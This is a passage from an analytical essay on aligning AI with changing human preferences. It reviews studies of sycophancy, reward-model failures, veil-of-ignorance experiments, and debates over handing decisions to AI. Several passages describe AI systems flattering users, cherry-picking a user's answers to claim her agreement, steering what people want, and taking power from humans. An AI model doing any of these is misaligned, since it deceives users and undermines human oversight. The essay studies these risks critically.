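People also change their answers when nobody is trying to persuade them. In a study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. They chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependants, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session.

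On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved difficult trade-offs. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two of a person's sessions were, the less similar their models were, though this relationship was weak. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired.

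Keswani and colleagues show that participants' answers are unstable, but not that their moral preferences underwent lasting change. Some answers changed within a single session. No AI system was trying to influence participants, so the results suggest how much people's answers vary without such influence. Hackenburg's control groups are important because a developer who compares users' answers before and after they use a system cannot attribute every difference to the system.

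This instability also lets a system get approval without persuading anyone. If Ana has a 20% chance of agreeing each time she is asked, independently of her other answers, a system that asks her three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one yes. It can then discard her other answers and report that she agreed.

### Flattery and staying with an assistant

Flattery can raise approval while leaving people's preferences about everything else unchanged. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) cite Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that flattery is pervasive in language models trained on human feedback. They also cite a 2025 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, in which training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more flattering. These findings concern the models' behavior and do not show that users came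 to want different things.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model how flattery could keep people using an assistant that no longer suits them. They assume that a user is less likely to use an assistant the further its picture of her values is from her actual values, and that flattery weakens this effect. The probability that she uses it is exp(−*γ*(1 − *s*)*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the picture and her values, *γ* is her sensitivity to that distance and *s* is the amount of flattery. With their usual sensitivity of 5 and a distance of 0.5, she uses an honest assistant (*s* = 0) 29% of the time. If *s* is 0.8, she uses it 78% of the time. The formula is an assumption that nobody has fitted to data about real users.

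### Forbidding influence

The obvious response is to forbid AI systems from influencing people's preferences, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples this leaves doing nothing as the only permissible policy. They define influence as making a person's preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing.

Any useful adviser breaks a rule against changing people's preferences. A doctor who explains a diagnosis changes which treatment her patient wants, and a good violin teacher changes what her pupil enjoys hearing. If an assistant tells a latrine-clearer that people of low birth run shops in the next town, she may start to want a shop. The assistant would have to hide this from her to keep her preferences as they were, and hiding it would benefit the council.

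An assistant can slow changes in a person's values just by reflecting her past values back at her. In Tomašev and colleagues' main model, a person's values move towards whatever suits her changing surroundings, while her assistant pulls them towards its picture of the values she has held in the past. Suppose that at each step she closes 5% of the gap between her values and her surroundings, and the assistant's picture closes 10% of the gap between itself and her values. Without the assistant's pull, she ends up about 20 steps behind her surroundings. If the assistant also pulls her 10% of the way towards its picture at each step, she ends up about 40 steps behind.

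A weaker rule allows influence if the person would rank the result at least as high as what would happen if the system did nothing, whichever preferences they could come to have. Carroll and colleagues treat the person with each set of preferences as a different possible self. From the policies that pass this test, they propose choosing one that can't be improved for some of these selves without making things worse for others. In effect, they apply a unanimity principle to the possible selves of one person.

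In Ana's case, only leaving her alone passes the test. Lessons fail by her altered preferences, 2 to 10, and videos fail by her original preferences, 6 to 10. Every mixture of the two also fails. The test therefore rules out the lessons because of a taste that Ana doesn't have and that only the videos could give her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the test may often permit only inaction.

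### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, call preventing influence an implausible goal and propose regulating it instead. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A system should try to improve people's well-being over time, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it must limit the conflict between these layers.
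- Reflective endorsement: the person must not look back on what happened with too much dissatisfaction.
- Bounded influence: it may move her preferences only so far, and only so fast, compared with some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it must not increase her factual errors about things that affect her preferences.
- Empowerment: the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

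Several of these constraints would not protect Ana. Kanwal and Tran measure reflective endorsement by a person's final preferences, and by then Ana is delighted with the videos. The videos need not tell her anything false, and they conflict with her musical ambition only until she loses it. Bounded influence and empowerment are more likely to help her. The first limits how far her tastes can move, and the second counts against letting her lose the chance to become a violinist while the system is unsure what she wants.

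The limit on influence needs some revision, however, because it compares a person's average expected preferences with and without the system's policy. Suppose her attitude to a proposal, on a scale from −10 to 10, would stay at 0 without the system. A system with equal chances of pushing it to −10 or 10 would leave the average at 0, so it would appear to have no influence. Measuring the expected size of the change would avoid this problem.

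The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran suggest it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences already reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. In the village, that baseline is a girl's ordinary upbringing under the hierarchy. An assistant that taught her about other villages would quickly use up its influence budget, while the council's influence would not count, because it is part of the baseline. Kanwal and Tran leave the baselines and thresholds to future work, and they have not tested the proposal on people.

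Tomašev and colleagues are more concerned that assistants will hold people to their past values. They propose adaptive alignment, in which an assistant pulls a person less strongly towards her past values when they fit her surroundings badly, and restores the pull once she has adapted. In their simulations, which use no human data, this helps simulated people recover from sudden changes in social norms, especially if the assistant also updates its picture of them faster.

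The proposal works well only if society is changing for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and note that strong attachment to past values could protect people when respect for human rights is declining. In their model, a person does better the more closely her values match her social environment. If a woman who believed in equal rank moved to the village, an adaptive assistant would detect the mismatch and reduce its support for her values until she had adjusted to the hierarchy.

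### Which influence is legitimate

We cannot tell from the model's scores whether an influence is legitimate because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same scores can describe welcome or unwelcome influence, depending on the story. Suppose Ana is a heavy drinker who values a year of drinking at 6 and a sober year at 3. After one sober year, she would value them at 1 and 10. These are the same figures as in the example of lessons and videos, but most people would be glad if a system persuaded her to stop drinking.

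One proposal is that a system may change people's minds only by giving them true information and good reasons. This would rule out flattery and nagging, but users could not enforce it themselves, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that people rarely notice when a persuader's claims are wrong. Someone else would have to check for omissions as well as errors, because a set of true claims can still leave out the other side's case. The proposal may also be too strict. A teacher who plays Bach to her pupils every morning changes their taste without giving them reasons, and few parents would object.

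People can also consent to being changed, as they do when they hire a music teacher or see a therapist. Before the first year, someone could ask Ana whether she would accept coming to prefer videos to the violin. She would then be answering Christman's question, whether a person would resist the way her preference is developing, while she still has her original values. But the system that stands to gain from her answer shouldn't be the one asking, and a single answer may not be stable. Giving earlier preferences a veto also has a drawback, since Bob the believer would refuse any conversation that might change his mind.

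Developers could also stop rewarding a system for changes it causes. Carroll and colleagues compare several objectives, including one that scores a system by the preferences people would have developed without it. Ana's tastes would not have changed without the videos, so the lessons score higher on this standard, 12 to 6. The standard gives a system no credit for improving people's preferences, and a system following it would still push Derek into poetry. But the standard removes the reward for making people easier to please.

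To apply this standard, developers need to know what people would have wanted without the system, and the best evidence comes from similar people who have not used it. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure how much of the effect they found remained after ten months because they had a control group. If everyone in a society relied on the same assistant from childhood, they might all prefer the life it had arranged for them, and researchers would have no one to compare them with.

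## Choosing principles for powerful AI systems

If users' later approval cannot show that an AI system has served them well, its developers need some other standard for how it should behave. Suppose the village council orders a system that will advise households, share out grain and teach children. Every adult wants it to uphold the ranks, although few have thought much about why. The developers have to decide how much that shared wish should count.

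### Adding up preferences

The traditional answer is that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the technical argument for this to a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that every person maximises expected utility, that the system does too, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

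*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Such a system would uphold the hierarchy. If a landowner prefers the hierarchy to the open order by 8 units, a tenant by 3 and a latrine-clearer by 1, the weighted sum is higher for the hierarchy whatever positive weights the developers choose. But the theorem takes respect for unanimity as a premise, so it gives anyone who doubts that premise no reason to accept it.

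In practice, developers use a looser method in which raters compare pairs of responses. The developers fit a reward model, a formula that tends to give higher scores to the responses raters chose. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a rater picks one response over another depends on the difference between the two responses' scores. The developers then train the system to produce high-scoring responses.

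*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that this method can fail even to respect unanimity.

Suppose a reward model scores answers by their detail and warmth, both measured relative to a standard answer, C. Two-thirds of the raters value detail and warmth equally, while the rest dislike detail and do not care about warmth. The raters compare only A, B and C.

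| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

The two groups disagree about every pair they compare, and the weights that best fit their choices are about 0.47 for detail and 0 for warmth. Answer D is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer than C. Both groups prefer D, the majority for its warmth and the minority for its brevity. But the learned formula gives warmth no weight, so it scores D below C.

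In this example, the raters never compared C with D. Ge and colleagues show that the same thing can happen even if they did, and even if the developers know every rater's complete ranking. Their construction places a near-copy beside each of three answers. Two nearly identical answers get nearly the same score, so ranking them wrongly costs very little, and the disputes about more distant answers determine the weights. The theorem covers Bradley–Terry and a wide class of similar methods. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a wrong value in the published proof, but add that correcting it establishes the result.)

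The Bradley–Terry method can violate unanimity when it scores answers by a weighted sum of features. It would respect unanimity if developers could give each answer whatever score fitted best and raters compared every pair. But developers need a formula that also covers answers no rater has seen, so Ge and colleagues propose a different rule. It allows only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that contradict no unanimous preference. Among the answers that could come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that wins the most majority comparisons, and it fills the other places in the same way.

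Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible formula, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network of any fixed width with suitable limits on its parameters. Three raters are enough for this to happen in both cases. For weighted sums, they recover unanimity under idealised conditions, where the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features evenly and the two answers always differ by the same amount. This suggests that developers should pay attention to which comparisons they collect.

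Nasipuri and colleagues instead adjust each answer's weighted-sum score, using the smallest total adjustment that makes the scores respect unanimous preferences. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can rank them only in that order or its reverse, but with a weight of 1, adding 1.001 to the middle answer's score puts it first. These adjustments do not carry over to new answers, so the method also penalises weights that violate unanimous preferences without them. On one real dataset, its weights violated 16.12% fewer unanimous and majority preferences in total than Bradley–Terry weights.

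The reward model's failure to follow a unanimous preference does not support the critic's objection to the village. The failure arises accidentally from geometry and could override a shared preference for honesty as easily as one for rank. Developers have good reason to fix it, but a fixed reward model would pass both preferences on to the system it trains.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers misdescribe their work when they say they align AI systems with preferences. Raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. Their choices are evidence about a standard, so it would be better to discuss that standard openly. The paper proposes that each system should meet the norms appropriate to its role. For example, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live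 up to the ideal of a good assistant.

On this account, a good assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants. It helps her understand her options when she faces a hard choice, and leaves the decision to her. It lets her values change without manipulating her, and it may refuse to help her harm others. Such an assistant should answer a latrine-clearer's questions about other villages truthfully, but it should not campaign for the open order whenever she asks about something unrelated.

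This is sensible guidance for serving one person, but somebody must also choose the norms for a system that shares out the whole village's grain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by the system to negotiate its norms. Where negotiation is impractical, developers could use the norms those people would agree to if they did negotiate. They argue that this is more feasible than aggregating everyone's preferences, because people can agree on a few requirements without agreeing on how to rank every outcome.

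The villagers would quickly reach agreement, and the system would uphold the ranks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss giving more weight, or even a veto, to the people whom a decision affects most. Neither would change the result, because the latrine-clearers prefer the hierarchy too. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue more generally, in the position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, that people with bad values may simply endorse those values when they negotiate.

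A stricter and less vulnerable version of the proposal requires developers to be able to justify a system's norms to each person on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. A latrine-clearer might have reasonable grounds to reject a rule that bars her from owning land, even though she does not reject it. A unanimous agreement can therefore fail this test, but only given a judgement about what is reasonable that does not come from the agreement itself.

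### Choosing without knowing one's place

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own position in society. The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested using the veil to choose principles for AI systems. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023).

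Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The other three were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Some positions offered much bigger harvests than others. Participants chose between an assistant that helped the most disadvantaged members and one that collected as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the best positions. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

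| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

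An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their positions chose to help the worst-off, about 72% of those behind the veil would do so.

The researchers then gave participants new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. Some people who had gained from their principle now stood to lose by it. In the second study, 66% of the people in this group who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their position. Among those who had chosen the biggest harvest, 29% of those who chose behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 33% of those who had known their position.

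So choosing behind the veil seems to make people favour the worst-off more often and stand by that choice more firmly. Participants' explanations suggest that they were motivated more by fairness than by caution. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But people may cite fairness as the reason for a choice they made on other grounds. The fifth study suggests that the wording of the principles may have caused part of the effect, but the study was small, so it is weak evidence that the veil makes no difference under neutral labels. Keeping to a principle in a second round of a game also shows less commitment than endorsing it after serious thought.

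The veil would probably make the landowners less attached to the ranks. But a latrine-clearer who did not know her rank might still believe that the gods had ordained the ranks, and so choose a system that upheld them. Rawls meant his veil to hide people's religious and moral convictions as well, but researchers cannot make participants forget what they believe. The principle of helping the worst-off also concerns how people fare, so if the latrine-clearers fare better under the hierarchy than anyone would in the open order, a system that follows this principle will uphold the hierarchy.

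### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target he called coherent extrapolated volition. Kazeev and Phan summarise it as what humanity would collectively want if people were more rational, more knowledgeable and more united. It resembles philosophers' ideal-advisor theories, except that an AI system would have to work out the advice and act on it.

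Whether an unreflective preference survives extrapolation depends on the method the system uses. If the system only corrects a latrine-clearer's factual errors, it will remove a false fear of the open order but may leave her reverence for rank intact, as Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would. If it estimates what she would want if she had grown up elsewhere, the reverence will probably go too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that informed preferences are a reasonable target when people change their minds because they have learned something, but that some changes in values leave a person no better informed than before.

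The proposal covers all of humanity, so the village's unanimity would be a small part of its evidence. Most of humanity might favour the open order on reflection, and the system would then overrule the villagers partly because of what strangers would want. The villagers could ask why those wishes should govern their affairs. A developer could avoid that complaint by extrapolating only the villagers' wishes, but might find that they still wanted the ranks.

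Nobody can check the answer directly, either. If a system predicts that the latrine-clearers would reject the ranks after long reflection, and they deny it, we would expect that denial whether the prediction was wrong or they had not yet reflected. Developers could test the method on easier cases, such as predicting how people's opinions change over a weekend of deliberation. Success would be encouraging, but it would not show that the method could predict what people would conclude after a lifetime of thought.

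### Recording people's reasons

Mongin complained that a bare preference leaves out the reasons for it. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI systems and the institutions around them. A preference ranking cannot show that someone values honesty because it enables trust, and it can record addiction or social pressure in exactly the same way as a considered commitment. More is lost as the information passes between institutions. A user wants meaningful connection, but the recommender system measures engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue.

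Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would separate lasting values from passing wants, represent shared norms, and track why people hold their values so that a system could apply those values to new situations. In the village, such a model might record that one tenant wants peace, one latrine-clearer reveres her landowner, and another fears losing her grain. The developers would then know that the agreement was partly spurious and that a guaranteed supply of grain might end it.

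They would still have to judge whether the reverence is good. Edelman and colleagues want their models to pick out what most people would recognise as legitimate values, but leave open which values a community should endorse. Most villagers would recognise deference as a legitimate value. A richer description therefore helps most when people's preferences fail to express their values, and much less when the whole village holds a value the critic thinks is bad. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

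AI companies already write some of their principles in ordinary language. Anthropic, which develops Claude, asked raters to judge whether responses were helpful, honest and harmless, and later used a written constitution to guide comparisons. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec. Edelman and colleagues object that such texts do not specify what values are or how they fit together, so developers depend on the model's interpretation and have to keep patching principles that turn out to be too vague. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

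Small differences in wording could matter a great deal in the village. Suppose a latrine-clearer asks the council's system to help her persuade her daughter to accept her rank.

- A principle that it should follow users' wishes would tell the system to help.
- A principle that it should serve people's long-term interests would require an account of what is good for them, and a way of weighing the daughter's interests against her mother's.
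- A principle that it should do what users would endorse on reflection would require a prediction about how the mother's views would change.

A text containing all three would need a rule for which takes priority. Even when principles agree, training may not follow them. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter, so their results imply that a response can be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another and still get a lower score. They think unanimity is a more realistic concern here than among human raters, because a handful of principles will agree about a comparison much more often than a crowd will.

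### A floor beneath preferences

Kazeev and Phan think developers should stop treating people's aggregate preferences as the target. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent punishment in a given month, and list support for caste segregation in India among the widely held values an AI system should not endorse. A system that faithfully represented local opinion would have to accommodate such views.

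Their alternative is a minimum of four commitments. The objective is competence, meaning that the system actually solves people's problems. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how it may pursue that objective. Beyond these commitments, systems should adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

Treating honesty as a constraint prevents a system from deceiving people even when deception would improve outcomes. A system designed only to improve outcomes might learn that patients take their medicine more reliably if it exaggerates the benefits. Kazeev and Phan regard this as the mirror image of flattery, and their floor rules out both. The council's system could not tell children that questioning their rank brings bad harvests, or invent similar stories about the hierarchy's evils.

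The floor gives less reason to reject the hierarchy itself than Kazeev and Phan suppose. They define lawfulness by whether officials apply rules predictably and impersonally, whatever the rules are. The village's council might enforce its land rule with perfect consistency. An AI system could then explain the rule accurately, admit honestly that the rule is based only on birth, and competently help the council enforce it. By Kazeev and Phan's test, a disagreement is reasonable if no external benchmark settles it and neither side's position violates the floor. A preference for fixed ranks that rests on no factual error seems to pass. To exclude it, they would need to add a moral principle, perhaps that nobody's birth should limit her rights, but that principle would lack the external benchmark they claim for the other four.

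They anticipate the complaint that the floor is a product of one culture. They concede that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but answer that we can still check accuracy against reality and competence against results, and cannot check attitudes to rank in the same way. This is a fair reply for the four commitments, and it shows why the extra principle would be harder to defend. They also argue that a democratic procedure can make a norm legitimate without making it correct, which is Broome's point about lost votes.

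### Handing decisions to AI systems

If a whole generation shared mistaken values, powerful AI systems could make those values permanent. In a 2026 episode of ForeCast, the podcast of the research organisation Forethought, the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein calls locking in current human values a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. He thinks leaving the future to drift would be barely better.

A future that delighted every human could still lose most of its possible value. As a rough example, it might contain 10 billion people whose lives are worth 1 unit each, and a trillion digital minds whose lives could also be worth 1 but are worth 0.01 because nobody has considered their welfare. The total would be 20 billion units out of a possible 1,010 billion, or about 2%. The humans' approval is no evidence against this loss, because the loss falls on the digital minds, and nobody asked them whether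 they approved.

If the humans never create the digital minds, the total is 10 billion units, an even smaller share. But that outcome is bad for no one who exists, so only someone who counts the value of possible lives will regard it as a loss. The calculation also assumes that digital minds can have welfare and that value adds up across individuals. A critic could reject either assumption and still worry about making today's values permanent, since earlier generations were confident that slavery was acceptable.

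Adelstein's remedy is to build AI systems that people trust to do reflective moral philosophy, and then hand them high-stakes decisions. He considers this the most likely route to a great future. The villagers' unanimous preference would have no authority over such a system, though it might be useful evidence about their welfare. Adelstein leans towards telling the systems to do what is objectively good rather than what people would want on reflection, but he expects the two instructions to produce the same results eventually. If they don't, the developers' choice between them matters a great deal.

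One objection is that nobody may be able to tell whether the systems are good at moral philosophy. People can check a bridge design by seeing whether the bridge stands, but they may have no comparable check for a moral conclusion. If a system reaches a conclusion that its developers find strange, the system may have made an error, or the developers may have failed to follow the argument. If they train the system to avoid such conclusions, they risk locking in mediocre moral views. The episode considers using AI systems to design the tests, and training systems with different rules of reasoning to see whether they converge. Adelstein's interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubts that having AI systems evaluate themselves and one another would work well enough. Convergence would be reassuring only if the systems were fairly independent. If they had all learned from the same human writing, their agreement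 might have the same weakness as the agreement of villagers who grew up under the same council.

Legitimacy is a separate problem, because an AI system could have correct moral views and still have no right to rule. AI systems could gain power in several ways. Voters could elect them as representatives, which would give them a mandate for as long as people could vote them out. Governments could extend political rights to digital minds. Or humans could gradually lose control without anyone authorising the change.

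The case for extending rights to digital minds appeals to democratic principles. Suppose there are 10 billion humans and a trillion digital minds, and a 10% chance that the digital minds deserve votes. Denying them votes wrongly excludes 100 billion voters in expectation, ten times the number of humans. But including them would leave humans with about 1% of the votes, and whoever created the digital minds could decide the election in advance by choosing what they wanted. If someone manufactures voters to agree, their agreement deserves no more deference than that of Huxley's Epsilons, even if each voter deserves good treatment.

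Adelstein and Moorhouse also discuss whether humans should be able to take back control. If they can, they may use that power just when the systems reach an unfamiliar truth, but without it a mistake may be permanent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the systems' values are good and a 10% chance that they are terrible. If humans can take back control, they do so in 30% of the good cases and 60% of the terrible ones. Let good AI rule be worth 100 and human rule 20.

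| Value of terrible AI rule | Irreversible handoff | Reversible handoff |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 80 | 65.6 |
| −500 | 40 | 49.6 |

The irreversible handoff is better if the worst outcome is moderately bad, and worse if it is very bad. These figures are invented, but the comparison favours keeping control for anyone who thinks the worst outcomes could be far worse than the best are good. The comparison also assumes people know that the chance of terrible values is only 10%, which they could not know without a good way to evaluate the systems.

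### To criticise, to veto and to steer

Suppose the developers of the council's system conclude that the hierarchy is worse than the open order, whatever the villagers prefer. They could build this conclusion into the system in three ways. The system could tell anyone who asked why hereditary rank is unjust. It could refuse certain tasks, such as drafting a law that extends the land rule to orchards. Or it could steer the village towards the open order, by allocating grain so as to weaken the landowners or by gradually changing what people want.

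The developers can criticise the hierarchy if they have good reasons for thinking it worse, and the villagers can answer those reasons or ignore them. The developers need stronger grounds to veto it. If the village chooses an inferior site for its well, the system should point this out and then help dig. Refusing makes sense only if the task would wrong somebody, as the orchard law plausibly would. If the system refuses, the council can still write the law itself.

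Steering also requires choosing a goal and a way to reach it. The developers may know that the open order is better than the hierarchy without knowing whether it is better than a reformed hierarchy with an elected council, or whether trying to reach it would start a feud over land. Knowing that the open order is better also does not give them the right to try to bring it about, and an AI system does not acquire that right by being well informed.

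Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Let *G* be the gain from acting on a correct verdict and *L* the loss from acting on a mistaken one. Acting is worthwhile in expectation only if the probability that the verdict is correct exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). The figures below are illustrative.

| Use of the verdict | Gain if correct | Loss if mistaken | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise | 2 | 1 | 33% |
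| Veto | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| Steer | 10 | 50 | 83% |

Developers who were 75% confident could justify criticism and a veto but not steering. The loss from mistaken steering is large partly because steering can destroy the evidence of the mistake, since the villagers will no longer complain if the system changes what they want. A mistake in a widely used model would also affect every community that relied on it.

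The uses can overlap. A system is steering if it criticises the ranks in every conversation, more persuasively than any villager, or if it runs the only granary and refuses to open it until the council repeals the land rule. Developers would have to limit how often the system volunteers its opinion and make sure people could get grain and advice elsewhere.

Much of the disagreement between the standards in this section is about what they should be used for. Kazeev and Phan's constraints work as vetoes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow an assistant to discourage a user from harming others and to refuse to help, but they oppose building a single system to optimise everyone's lives, partly because it would concentrate so much power. Adelstein wants AI systems to steer what happens. If he is right that they could become better moral philosophers than people, that is an excellent reason to let them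 criticise, since people could then examine their arguments before deciding whether to give them a larger role.

Teaching children is the hardest case, because any curriculum will shape what they want. A system that teaches respect for rank steers them towards the hierarchy, one that teaches equality steers them away from it, and one that refuses to teach leaves their education to the council. The developers cannot avoid influencing the children, but they can have the system teach them to read, tell them truthfully how other villages live, and let them question their teachers. The council did not ask for this, so the developers would have to defend it as something they owed the children, who had no part in their parents' agreement.
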